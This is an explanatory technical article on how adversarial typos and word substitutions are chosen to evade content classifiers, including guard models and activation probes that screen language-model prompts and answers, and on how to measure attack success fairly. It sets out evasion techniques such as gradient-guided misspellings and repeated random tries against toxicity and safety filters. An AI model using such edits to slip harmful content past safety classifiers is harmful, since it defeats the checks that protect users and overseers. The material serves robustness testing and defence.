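# Adversarial text edits against content classifiers: how the edits are chosen and when guided choice beats random typos

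## How content classifiers read text, and why small edits matter

A content classifier is a trained model that scores a text for breaking a content rule and flags the text when the score reaches a threshold. The rule may concern insults, spam or dangerous instructions. Websites run these classifiers on readers' comments, and companies that offer language models run them on users' requests and the models' answers.

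An edit is a change to characters or words that leaves the meaning clear to a human reader. A few edits can be enough to make a classifier allow a text it had flagged. A random edit puts a random replacement in a random place, without information from any model. A guided edit uses a model's scores, gradients or activations to choose the place or the replacement. The two kinds can give very different figures for how well the same classifier withstands edited text, so interpreting a figure requires knowing which kind the test used.

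In February 2017, soon after Google and Jigsaw released an online demonstration of Perspective, their toxicity-scoring service, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, took sample sentences from the site and altered the abusive words until the scores fell. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one sentence's score from 84% to 20%. They also reported, without figures, that the service was "somewhat robust" to random changes to toxic words. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports that the service had not significantly improved since the 2017 attack. Later in 2017, Belinkov and Bisk, in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, replaced one letter in every word of German test sentences with a neighbouring key. The translation system Nematus fell from 34.22 to 0.61 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of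 overlap with a reference translation, although a native speaker had no trouble translating a passage of scrambled German. Because every word contained a typo, this result concerns noise in general more than well-chosen edits.

### From text to verdict

A classifier turns a text into a score, usually between 0 and 1, and people set a separate rule that turns the score into a verdict. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt if its unsafe score is 0.43 or more, sends it to review if the model is too uncertain, and otherwise allows it. It also has a stricter setting with a threshold of 0.35. A prompt that scores 0.40 is refused only under the stricter setting. A robustness figure therefore applies only to a particular combination of model and threshold.

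The rule can be more elaborate than a single cut-off. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) checks a language model's answer as it appears and produces a new probability after every token (a word or piece of a word). It flags the answer if the probability is very high after one token or above a lower threshold after two tokens in a row, and it does not remove the flag later.

The score estimates how likely a violation is, but it is a poor measure of how bad the violation would be. *Machine Learning Suites for Online Toxicity Detection* (2018) makes this point about Perspective, which gave an apology posted on Twitter a toxicity score of 0.77. The paper suggests that the word "suck" was partly responsible.

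A toy classifier, invented for illustration, makes the arithmetic visible. It ignores capital letters and adds up fixed word weights:

$$z = -2.0 + 0.3\,n_{\text{you}} + 0.6\,n_{\text{complete}} + 3.2\,n_{\text{idiot}}$$

Here each $n$ is the number of times the word appears. All other words, including misspelt ones, have weight 0. The classifier flags a text when $z$ is at least 0. The formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts $z$ into a probability, with $z = 0$ giving 0.5.

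| Text | z | Probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a complete idiot | 2.1 | 0.89 | flagged |
| Yuo are a complete idiot | 1.8 | 0.86 | flagged |
| You are a compelte idiot | 1.5 | 0.82 | flagged |
| You are a complete idoit | -1.1 | 0.25 | allowed |

All four sentences mean the same thing to a reader. Only the last edit removes enough weight to carry the score across the threshold.

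No serious classifier is this crude, but some have behaved almost as crudely. When Hosseini's group inserted "not" before the insult, so that a sentence said the other person was not an idiot, Perspective's score fell only from 84% to 73%. The toy classifier's score would not change at all, because "not" has no weight.

### Three forms of content classifier

The first form is a fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a network that converts each token of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. The best-known example is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Fine-tuning means training such a network further on labelled texts, with a small added layer that outputs the score. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) fine-tuned BERT and its close relative RoBERTa, which have 110 and 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that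 training sets). The resulting classifiers were right 78 to 86% of the time on test sets with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts, and 93 to 95% of the time on Wikipedia comments in their natural mix. The Wikipedia result is only slightly better than the 92% or so that a classifier would get by never flagging anything, because only 7.9% of those comments were toxic.

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify content, usually by answering "safe" or "unsafe". Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters, gives this answer as its first output token. Because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the probability of "unsafe" can serve as the score. This score is more reliable in some models than in others. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports nearly equal F1 for the guard models WildGuard (84.83) and LLaDA-Guard (84.91). F1 combines the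 share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. However, WildGuard's probabilities matched the true labels less well, which matters to someone using them to judge how close a text came to getting the opposite verdict, though not to someone who only counts verdicts.

Guard models also have their own lists of forbidden categories, and a tester can mistake a mismatch between those categories and the test data for a weakness in the model. Furniturewala and Zubiaga left the Wikipedia comments out of their main Llama Guard 2 experiments because the model's categories do not cover speech that is merely rude. Llama Guard 2 caught only about 6.5% of the unedited toxic comments.

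The remaining form, the activation probe, is a small classifier that reads a language model's activations instead of the text. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes for each token at each layer, or stage of processing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to 2016, when researchers used probes to find out what information a network's layers held. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is built like the toy classifier, with one weight per activation and a constant. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) read activations while the language model is writing, and the developers average the results over neighbouring tokens so that one isolated high score does not flag a harmless answer.

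Probes take little compute to run. In a comparison it calls preliminary, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports an F1 of 86.86 for a linear probe with 5,377 parameters and 76.85 for Llama-Guard-3-8B, which has about 8 billion. The probe's parameter count excludes the language model that supplies the activations, but a chat service has to run that model on the text anyway. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores between 83 and 99% on three benchmarks for much larger probes, with 12.6 million parameters (still less than 0.2% of the language model they read), and leaves their robustness to adversarial text for future work. However, *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites earlier studies in which probes learned trigger words, or only weakly separated harmful from harmless texts on the same topic. A typo might easily disrupt a probe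 that depends on trigger words, unless the language model has already recovered the intended word by the layer the probe reads.

### Tokens, embeddings and gradients

All three forms depend on how a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words, word pieces and characters from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has an ID number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers, learned in training, that represents the token. The model computes everything else from these embeddings.

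If the last two letters of "doctor" are swapped, a reader still recognizes the word in "doctro". *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a study of fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers, lists how tokenizers split the misspelling. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer has "doctor" as a single token but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "##tro", where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. GPT-4o's tokenizer produces "doct" and "ro", and Llama 3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro". In each case, the input contains embeddings for the fragments instead of the embedding for "doctor".

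BERT's tokenizer splits a word by finding the longest piece in its vocabulary that matches the start of the word, then doing the same with what is left. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a typo for "nature", which becomes "nat", "##ue" and "##e". It also reports that performance fell further with a tokenizer that keeps only whole words and replaces every misspelling with one "unknown" token. The toy classifier treats misspellings in roughly this way, so it exaggerates the damage a typo does to a modern model, which can still get some information from the fragments.

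It is uncertain how much of a word's meaning the tokens of its misspelling carry. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a test of two French versions of BERT in which the tokens of misspelt words had little in common with those of the correct spellings, with average similarity ranging from 19% in legal text to 39% in medical text. But embeddings are only the start of the computation. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) fed a language model the same text cut into tokens in unusual ways, and separately fed it text with typos. Over the course of training, the resulting shift in the model's activations shrank and settled in the early and middle layers but grew in the final layer, where the output takes shape. The model had learned to repair much of the disruption, but not all of it. In the tests by Altıntaş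 and colleagues, the fourteen models lost about 15% of their accuracy on easy multiple-choice questions when the English text contained typos.

The last basic idea is the gradient, which measures how fast the score rises or falls when a number that goes into the model increases slightly. Developers use gradients for the parameters to train networks. A tester can instead compute gradients for the embeddings to estimate which words the score depends on most. This requires access to the model's internals, whereas Hosseini and colleagues used only scores.

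In the toy classifier, the gradient of $z$ for each word is its weight, which is 3.2 for "idiot". At $z = 2.1$, the slope of the probability for "idiot" is $p(1-p) \times 3.2$, or about 0.31, yet misspelling the word lowers the probability by 0.64. The numbers differ because the slope is accurate only for small changes, and losing a whole word is a large change. A gradient can therefore rank the words correctly but give the wrong size for the effect. In a deep network, where the curves are far more complicated, even the ranking may be wrong.

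### Where to edit, and what to put there

Every edit requires choosing where to change the text and what to put there. A method may use information from a model for one choice and make the other at random.

Random edits also involve both decisions. The typo generator in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) picks a word and a position in it, then randomly chooses whether to replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, insert a letter, delete one, or swap two. After each typo it halves that word's chance of being picked again, and it never edits numbers, since a typo there could change the meaning. These choices affect how strong a "random" test is, even though no model guides them.

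Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, measured what the choice of place is worth. They had a BERT classifier that judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, and it was right 92.9% of the time on clean text. They put one keyboard typo into each sentence, choosing the word in different ways:

| Word that received the typo | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean text) | 92.9% |
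| Word with the smallest gradient | 91.7% |
| Random word | 86.1% |
| Word with the largest gradient | 69.0% |

Guided choice of the word to misspell lowered the classifier's score by about 24 points, compared with about 7 for random choice. A typo in the word with the smallest gradient had almost no effect. Ten volunteers who had three seconds per sentence noticed the damaging typos less often than typos in low-gradient words such as "it".

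The gradient method lost its advantage as typos accumulated. With ten typos per sentence, random placement reduced accuracy to 39.3%, while the gradient method had stalled at 53.0%. Sun and colleagues explain that the gradient method kept choosing words that already contained typos.

The type of edit matters as well as its position. In the same experiments, hitting a neighbouring key did the most harm and inserting an extra letter the least. The researchers explain this by how the text is split into tokens, since an insertion such as "applee" often leaves most of the original pieces intact. An edit can also do damage without breaking a word into fragments. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, a slip most readers would pass over. Six of their fourteen models got the question wrong, although both spellings have tokens of their own.

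Small edits like these barely change some classifiers' scores. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then applied a fixed series of edits to a small set of spam messages, including misspellings such as "netw0rk cust0mer", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. The spam probability mostly changed only a little, and none of the messages passed as legitimate. The edits were not chosen by looking at the model, so better-placed ones might have worked. The messages may also have contained several signs of spam at once. Similarly, when an insult is repeated, the toy classifier can still detect it after one copy is misspelled. It scores "You idiot, you complete idiot" at 5.6, and misspelling one "idiot" lowers the score to 2.4, still well above the threshold.

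## Setting the limits of a test and counting successes

Withstanding a fixed series of edits, as the spam filter did, is much easier than withstanding a thousand variants of each message tried by someone who can see the score. Before choosing any edits, a tester therefore has to decide what the person making them can see of the classifier, how many edits and queries (trial submissions to the classifier) each text is allowed, and which edits count as valid.

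### Levels of access

A tester with full access can read the classifier's weights, gradients and activations. With less access, the tester submits a text and gets back either a score or only a label, "flagged" or "allowed". A tester with no access has to choose edits using a different source model and hope that they transfer to the classifier.

The toy classifier illustrates how much each level of access helps an attacker. It gives "You idiot, you complete idiot" a probability of 0.996. An attacker who can see the internals reads off the weight of 3.2 for "idiot". An attacker who sees only scores has to experiment, and finds that misspelling one "idiot" lowers the probability to 0.92 while misspelling "complete" leaves it at 0.99. An attacker who sees only labels gets "flagged" after any one misspelling, and learns nothing until an attempt misspells both copies of "idiot".

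The usual names for these levels are unreliable because, although "white-box" means access to the internals, the meaning of "black-box" varies. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, apply it to methods that read the classifier's probabilities. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, reserve it for methods that see only predictions, and call the use of probabilities "grey-box". Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, present BODEGA, a benchmark for misinformation classifiers. In BODEGA, a grey-box tester also has the training data and a general description of the classifier's design. Przybyła and colleagues consider this realistic because platforms rarely publish their models but tend to build them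 on the same few popular designs. Someone with the training data can also train a substitute classifier and query it without limit. A write-up should therefore list what the tester could see instead of relying on the label.

### Edit and query budgets

Yoo and colleagues point out that a text with $W$ words and $T$ possible replacements per word has $(T+1)^W - 1$ edited versions. A five-word insult with ten misspellings per word therefore has 161,050 edited versions, but only 1,050 if the edit budget is two words. The query budget limits how many of these the tester can try.

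Testers usually limit edits to a percentage of the words, but even a small percentage can mean many changes in a long text. Fazla and colleagues changed only 4.8% of the words in long news articles, but that is about 95 words in an article of 1,972. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found that readers considered texts with more altered words less clear and more suspicious, although they were no worse at telling whether the text was positive or negative.

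Query counts vary even more. Yoo's group attacked a BERT classifier of Yelp reviews with several search algorithms under the same rules for valid edits. The most thorough algorithm succeeded on 47.2% of the texts and used an average of 20,279 queries per success. A much simpler one, which ranked words by deleting each one, succeeded on 33.7% and used 189 queries per success. Whether the larger query count matters in practice depends on how many submissions a service accepts before it blocks the sender. BODEGA sets no cap on queries because services differ so much, but it records the number used. Yoo's group plotted success against the query limit, so readers can look up the success rate at the limit that applies to them.

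### Which edits count as valid

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort the rules for valid edits into four groups. An edited text may have to keep the original meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level, or avoid looking altered. Their examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Writing "winter's day" changes the meaning, "compares" breaks the grammar, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious because Shakespeare never used "gonna".

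Few tests need all four requirements. Deliberate misspellings break the rules of written English, and the sender of an insult may not mind if it looks odd. A test of a content classifier must still require edits to preserve meaning, because if an edit makes an insult harmless, the classifier is right to allow it.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier gets wrong after editing. For violating texts:

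$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{texts caught before editing but missed after it}}{\text{texts caught before editing}}$$

Suppose a tester has 1,000 violating texts and the classifier catches 900 of them. The tester edits those 900, and the classifier now misses 270. The attack success rate is 270/900, or 30%. Human readers then check the 270 and find the meaning intact in 180. Counting only those lowers the success rate to 180/900, or 20%.

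The 20% may underestimate the classifier's weakness. The search stopped at the first version of each text that the classifier allowed, and for some of the 90 spoiled texts, another version might have passed and kept its meaning. A validity check inside the search would avoid this, but no human reader can judge hundreds of attempts per text, so testers tend to use an automatic check during the search and human readers afterwards.

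The sample size also matters. Chance alone makes the 30% uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way with 900 texts, and would make it uncertain by more than 9 with only 90.

Przybyła's group calls this kind of test targeted, and calls a test untargeted if it counts any change of verdict. An untargeted success rate also includes harmless texts that the classifier flagged because of the edits. Those errors are worth measuring, but they do not help anyone get a violating text past the classifier.

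### Results at a fixed false-positive rate

Lowering a classifier's threshold makes it harder to evade, but also makes it flag more harmless texts. The toy classifier allows "You are a complete idoit", which scores -1.1. A threshold of -1.1 would catch it, but would also flag "Thank you for the complete list", which has the same score. A comparison of two classifiers is therefore fair only if both have the same false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts they flag. The tester sets each classifier's threshold so that the classifier flags, say, 1% of harmless texts, then reports the share of violating texts it catches before and after editing.

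A detector can have high accuracy even when it misses every violation. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) describes a hypothetical detector that screens 20,000 academic submissions for forbidden use of AI, catching 80% of violations with a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of the submissions break the rule, it catches 160 of the 200 violators and wrongly accuses 198 innocent authors, for an accuracy of 98.8%. If edits then let all 160 caught submissions pass, the detector would catch no violations, but its accuracy would fall only to 98.0%.

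AUROC, another common summary, is the probability that a randomly chosen violating text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It summarizes performance across all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of machine-written texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

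The tester should set the threshold in advance, on harmless texts that are not used in the rest of the test. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which evaluates detectors of instructions planted in the text that AI agents read, picks the 1% threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *MGTEVAL* (2026), a platform for testing detectors of machine-written text, sets the threshold beforehand and uses it for both clean and edited texts. Choosing a new threshold after seeing the edits would rely on information that is not available when the classifier is in use.

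### What human judges made of published edits

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known methods, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until the classification changes. TextFooler targeted BERT, and GeneticAttack targeted an LSTM, an older kind of network. Both models classified reviews as positive or negative.

Human judges compared each original with its edited version and rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The researchers had set 4 ("agree") as the pass mark. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one film review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its classification from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the edited text. Judges shown a shuffled mix of real and altered film reviews told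 them apart 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then kept TextFooler's search and tightened its rules. Both of its meaning checks use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. The researchers raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum between the original and edited sentence at 0.98, and rejected any replacement that introduced an error that a grammar checker could find. BERT was the target throughout.

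| Test set | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film review sentences (MR) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

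In the last two sets BERT had to judge how one sentence bears on another, for instance whether the second follows from the first.

The rule on word similarity reduced the attack's success rate the most. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%. Removing the rule on sentence similarity raised it to 22.9%, and removing the grammar checker raised it only to 5.8%. Much of TextFooler's original success therefore depended on replacements that were not close in meaning.

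Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to these methods when the edits have to preserve meaning and grammar. That is reasonable for the methods they tested, but classifiers may be weaker than the low success rates suggest. Although the strict thresholds make it likely that accepted edits are good, they may also reject good ones. Some valid edits still succeeded, such as changing "film" to "films" in a negative review, which made BERT classify it as positive. The results also do not cover typos, because a table of word embeddings usually has no entry for a misspelling such as "idoit".

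### How validity checks fail

Edit distance counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. BODEGA divides this count by the length of the longer text and subtracts the result from 1 to get a similarity score. Changing "idiot" to "idoit" in "He is now an idiot" takes two replacements and gives a score of 0.89. Changing "now" to "not" takes one replacement and gives a higher score, 0.94, even though it reverses the meaning. Edit distance suits a test that allows only typos, as long as no typo produces a different real word.

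Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that embedding similarity misses some obvious errors, though it should do better with meaning. They took news articles that TextFooler had edited and replaced the words it had changed with words of known types. Opposites lowered the similarity of the sentence embeddings about as much as synonyms did. Even random common words mostly left it above 0.80, while published methods often set their threshold at around 0.85 or lower.

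Embeddings of single words failed differently. The type these methods use separates synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, because its developers adjusted it to do so, but it is poor at detecting when a synonym fits the wrong sense of a word. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in some sentences, but not in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee also examined a method that takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. It replaced 26,600 words, only about 20% of them with a synonym for the right sense and 75% with a synonym for a wrong sense.

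Models trained specifically to score similarity can fail too. BODEGA uses one called BLEURT, and multiplies its score by the character similarity to rate each successful edit. It sets no minimum similarity because Przybyła and his co-authors saw no easy way to choose one that guarantees an unchanged meaning. Fazla and colleagues changed the verdict on over 99% of texts in some of BODEGA's tasks. Against a RoBERTa classifier on the fact-checking task, their edits had an average BLEURT score of 0.84. Human judges examined a sample of the group's edits, all from that task and nearly all aimed at that classifier. They found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made the text nonsensical. In fact-checking, one new name or date makes a different claim, but the high average score did not reflect how often the meaning had changed. The judging was part of a shared competition, where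 automatic measures agreed so poorly with people that *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) used human annotators.

Grammar checkers cannot detect when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning, and they miss many errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into sentences that the checker LanguageTool had passed, and it then reported an average of 0.97 errors. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that LanguageTool reported errors in 17.7% of edited texts, while people said the edits had introduced errors in 40.6%. Such a checker is no use for typo tests because it would reject nearly every edit.

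Human readers are the best available judges of meaning, but their answers about edited texts need to be compared with their answers about unedited ones. Dyrmishi's team showed 378 people short reviews, some original and some edited by nine published word-replacement methods. The readers gave 28% of the edited texts a different label from the original's. The edits can't account for all of that disagreement, because readers also disagreed with the official label for 11% of the unedited texts. Likewise, readers suspected a computer of altering 60% of the edited texts, but also 21% of the originals. Readers chose the expected label for 87.5% of the texts from the best method and 55.4% from the two worst, where guessing would give 50%. The wording of the question also matters. Morris and colleagues warn that people may call two sentences "similar" because they share most of their words, so their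 study asked directly about meaning.

A language model can judge far more texts than people can, at the price of errors that can bias the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the rate that a tester should expect to observe:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. In their example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The observed success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. The same could happen with two kinds of edit if the judge is more lenient with misspellings than with replaced words. Checking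 the judge against human answers separately for each classifier and each kind of edit would reveal this.

### Faults that spoil a result

Papers use different denominators to calculate success rates. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) divides the number of successes by all edited texts, including those the classifier got wrong before the edits. In the worked example, dividing the 270 new misses by all 1,000 texts gives 27%, while dividing by the 900 texts detected before editing gives 30%. Counting every text missed at the end, including the 100 missed from the start, gives 37% of all texts. Readers can't convert one figure into another without the detection rate for unedited text.

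An attack that gets more tries is more likely to succeed. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A random typo in "You are a complete idiot" hits the decisive word one time in five, so the chance of fooling the toy classifier is 20% with one try and 89% with ten. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that gave one method 392 tries and the other a single try. Unequal rules for valid edits also skew comparisons. TextFooler's published success rate was higher than GeneticAttack's, but when Morris and colleagues ran both searches on the film review sentences under TextFooler's rules, GeneticAttack's search did slightly better, at 95.0% against 91.1%, with about 40 times as many queries. Tables that copy success rates from several papers are therefore unreliable comparisons unless they also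 give the number of queries, the share of words changed and the similarity thresholds.

A success rate near 100% with no human ratings is a warning sign that the edits destroy the text's meaning, as is a rate that falls sharply when the validity rule becomes a little stricter. People find it hard to write valid edits too. In the 2021 comparison of human and machine edits, the human writers' success rate dropped to 49% when they had to preserve the sentiment and keep the text natural.

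A success rate for guided edits does not show how much the guidance contributed unless it is compared with a random control. Yoo and colleagues tested part of this by changing words in random order while still using the classifier's scores to choose each replacement. Against the BERT classifier of Yelp reviews, random order succeeded on 29.9% of the texts, compared with 33.7% when the method ranked words by deleting each in turn. With a different source of replacement words and slightly different validity rules, the figures were 72.3% for random order and 91.9% for ranked order. Ranking the words therefore raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points in the first setting and 20 in the second. A control that also draws the replacements at random, within the same budgets and validity rules, would measure the value of guidance as a whole. A stricter control would also match the positions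 of the edits.

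## Random typo-style edits as the baseline

A random control requires a program that generates typos. These programs share most of their operations but differ in how many typos they make, where they put them and how many versions of each text they produce. Changing these settings can give a very different result for the same classifier.

### How a generator makes typos

A typical generator picks a place in the text at random and then applies one of a few operations:

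| Operation | "idiot" becomes | What it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacent-key substitution | idipt | a finger landing on the next key |
| Swap | idoit | two keys struck in the wrong order |
| Deletion | idot | a missed key |
| Insertion | idiopt | a finger catching two keys at once |
| Look-alike character | idi0t | a scanner misreading a letter |
| Split word | idi ot | a stray space |

The toy classifier gives no weight to any of these spellings, so each would change its verdict on "You are a complete idiot". *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of language models that carry out tasks, also includes the missed space that joins two words. In the toy sentence, "completeidiot" removes two weighted words with one keystroke, so edits within a budget of n keystrokes can remove more than n weighted words.

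The replacement letter can come from a neighbouring key or be any letter. The same study uses random letters as a control because no human habit produces them. They usually lower the models' accuracy by up to a point more than neighbouring keys do. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in text written by the language model GPT-2. On a scale from 0 (the same output as for clean text) to 1, changing 30% of the characters shifted the output by 0.88 with random characters and 0.80 with neighbouring keys. The random characters included capitals, digits and punctuation marks, which may break words into stranger fragments.

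Scanning errors need their own mix of edit operations. To simulate them, *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), which classifies biomedical papers, gives substitutions a weight of one half and deletions and insertions a quarter each. The paper calls this a controlled stress test and does not claim to reproduce the errors of real document-reading software.

### Settings that change the result

A "5% typo rate" can mean 5% of characters or 5% of words. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$ chance of being damaged, and a ten-letter word has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance. With a per-word rate of 5%, the chance is 5% for both.

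The rule for choosing where to make the edit also matters. In "You are a complete idiot", a generator that picks one of the five words at random edits the insult one time in five. Picking one of the twenty letters at random raises this to one time in four, and picking at random among words of at least four letters raises it to one time in two.

Three typos in three different random words of the toy sentence hit "idiot" 60% of the time, compared with 20% when all three fall in one random word. Clustering the typos in one word also makes that word harder to read, so the tester gets fewer useful edits from the same number of keystrokes.

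Published tests vary widely in how heavily they edit the text. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests activation probes with ordinary typing errors that average 3.33 character edits per text, while other studies alter a third or more of the characters. Testing at several typo rates is more informative than testing at one. *KOMBO* (2026) raises the rate from 0 to 40% in steps of 5 on a Korean task in which models judge how one sentence bears on another. Models that read larger pieces of words lost accuracy quickly, while models that read single characters declined gradually, and the gap between the paper's own model and the best earlier one widened as the rate rose. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that read text as images, gives every model the same edited texts so that none looks better because it happened to get milder typos.

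The tester must also decide how many edited versions of each text to generate. One version per text is enough to estimate the average effect if the test set is large, but it does not show what happens when someone tries many random edits on the same text.

### The odds of success by repeated tries

One random misspelling gets the toy sentence past the classifier one time in five, and ten independent tries raise the chance to $1 - 0.8^{10} = 0.89$. The first success takes five tries on average, and reaching a 99% chance takes 21. Someone who never misspells the same word twice is certain to succeed by the fifth try.

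Longer texts can be much harder to get past the classifier by luck. Suppose a fifty-word text contains three copies of "idiot" and no other weighted words. Its score is $-2.0 + 3 \times 3.2 = 7.6$. Misspelling two copies still leaves 1.2, so all three must change. The number of ways to choose three words out of fifty is

$$\binom{50}{3} = \frac{50 \times 49 \times 48}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 19{,}600$$

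In a fifty-word text with three insults, a random choice of three words picks all three insults once in 19,600 tries on average. Ten tries have about a 0.05% chance of success, and it takes roughly 13,600 tries to reach an even chance. Misspelling more words per try improves the odds but degrades the text. The chance of including all three insults is 0.6% with ten misspelled words and 12% with 25, and it reaches 50% only with 40.

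A success rate measured on one version per text works in the formula for repeated tries only if all the texts are equally vulnerable. Suppose random typos succeed 40% of the time on half the texts and never on the others. The average for one try is 20%, as in the toy sentence, but after ten tries the classifier has missed only about 50% of the texts, not the 89% the formula gives. To measure the effect of repeated tries, a tester has to draw many versions of each text and report both the average success rate per version and the share of texts for which at least one version succeeded.

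### PL-Guard

*PL-Guard* (Krasnodębska, Seweryn et al., 2025) tests a broad range of content classifiers on random edits. Its test set contains 900 Polish texts, mostly answers written by language models. Of these, 200 are safe, and there are 50 for each of 14 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and self-harm. Annotators reviewed and corrected labels suggested by Llama Guard. Three annotators labelled the first 100 texts independently and agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Each later text had one annotator.

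The researchers edited each text by picking a number of edits from 1 to 20, with every number equally likely, and then choosing the type and position of each edit independently at random. The types include keyboard typos, scanning errors, changes to accents and other marks on Polish letters, and deleted, inserted, swapped or substituted characters. In one example, "otrzymuje" ("receives") became "otkzymuje" and "nielegalne" ("illegal") became "nelegalne".

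The researchers fine-tuned HerBERT (a Polish relative of BERT with about 124 million parameters), Llama-Guard-3-8B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B (a Llama model adapted to Polish). They trained each one on three sets of data, starting with 6,487 hand-labelled Polish texts, then adding 8,029 machine-translated examples from WildGuard's training data, and finally 135,497 from PolyGuard's. They compared these models with existing guard models and with general-purpose GPT models whose prompts listed the hazards. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe texts. For each GPT model, it shows results from the prompt that did best on clean text.

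| Classifier | Clean | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.690 | 0.703 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.852 | 0.769 | -0.083 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.841 | 0.542 | -0.299 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.859 | 0.803 | -0.056 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 0.745 | 0.665 | -0.080 |
| PolyGuard-Ministral | 0.871 | 0.814 | -0.057 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 | -0.042 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 | -0.091 |
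| Llama-Guard-3-8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 | -0.087 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, hand-labelled data | 0.889 | 0.782 | -0.107 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, plus WildGuard | 0.886 | 0.789 | -0.097 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, plus both | 0.938 | 0.814 | -0.124 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, hand-labelled data | 0.815 | 0.721 | -0.094 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, plus WildGuard | 0.891 | 0.794 | -0.097 |
| Llama-PLLuM-8B, plus both | 0.929 | 0.748 | -0.181 |
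| HerBERT, hand-labelled data | 0.927 | 0.913 | -0.014 |
| HerBERT, plus WildGuard | 0.931 | 0.901 | -0.030 |
| HerBERT, plus both | 0.935 | 0.879 | -0.056 |

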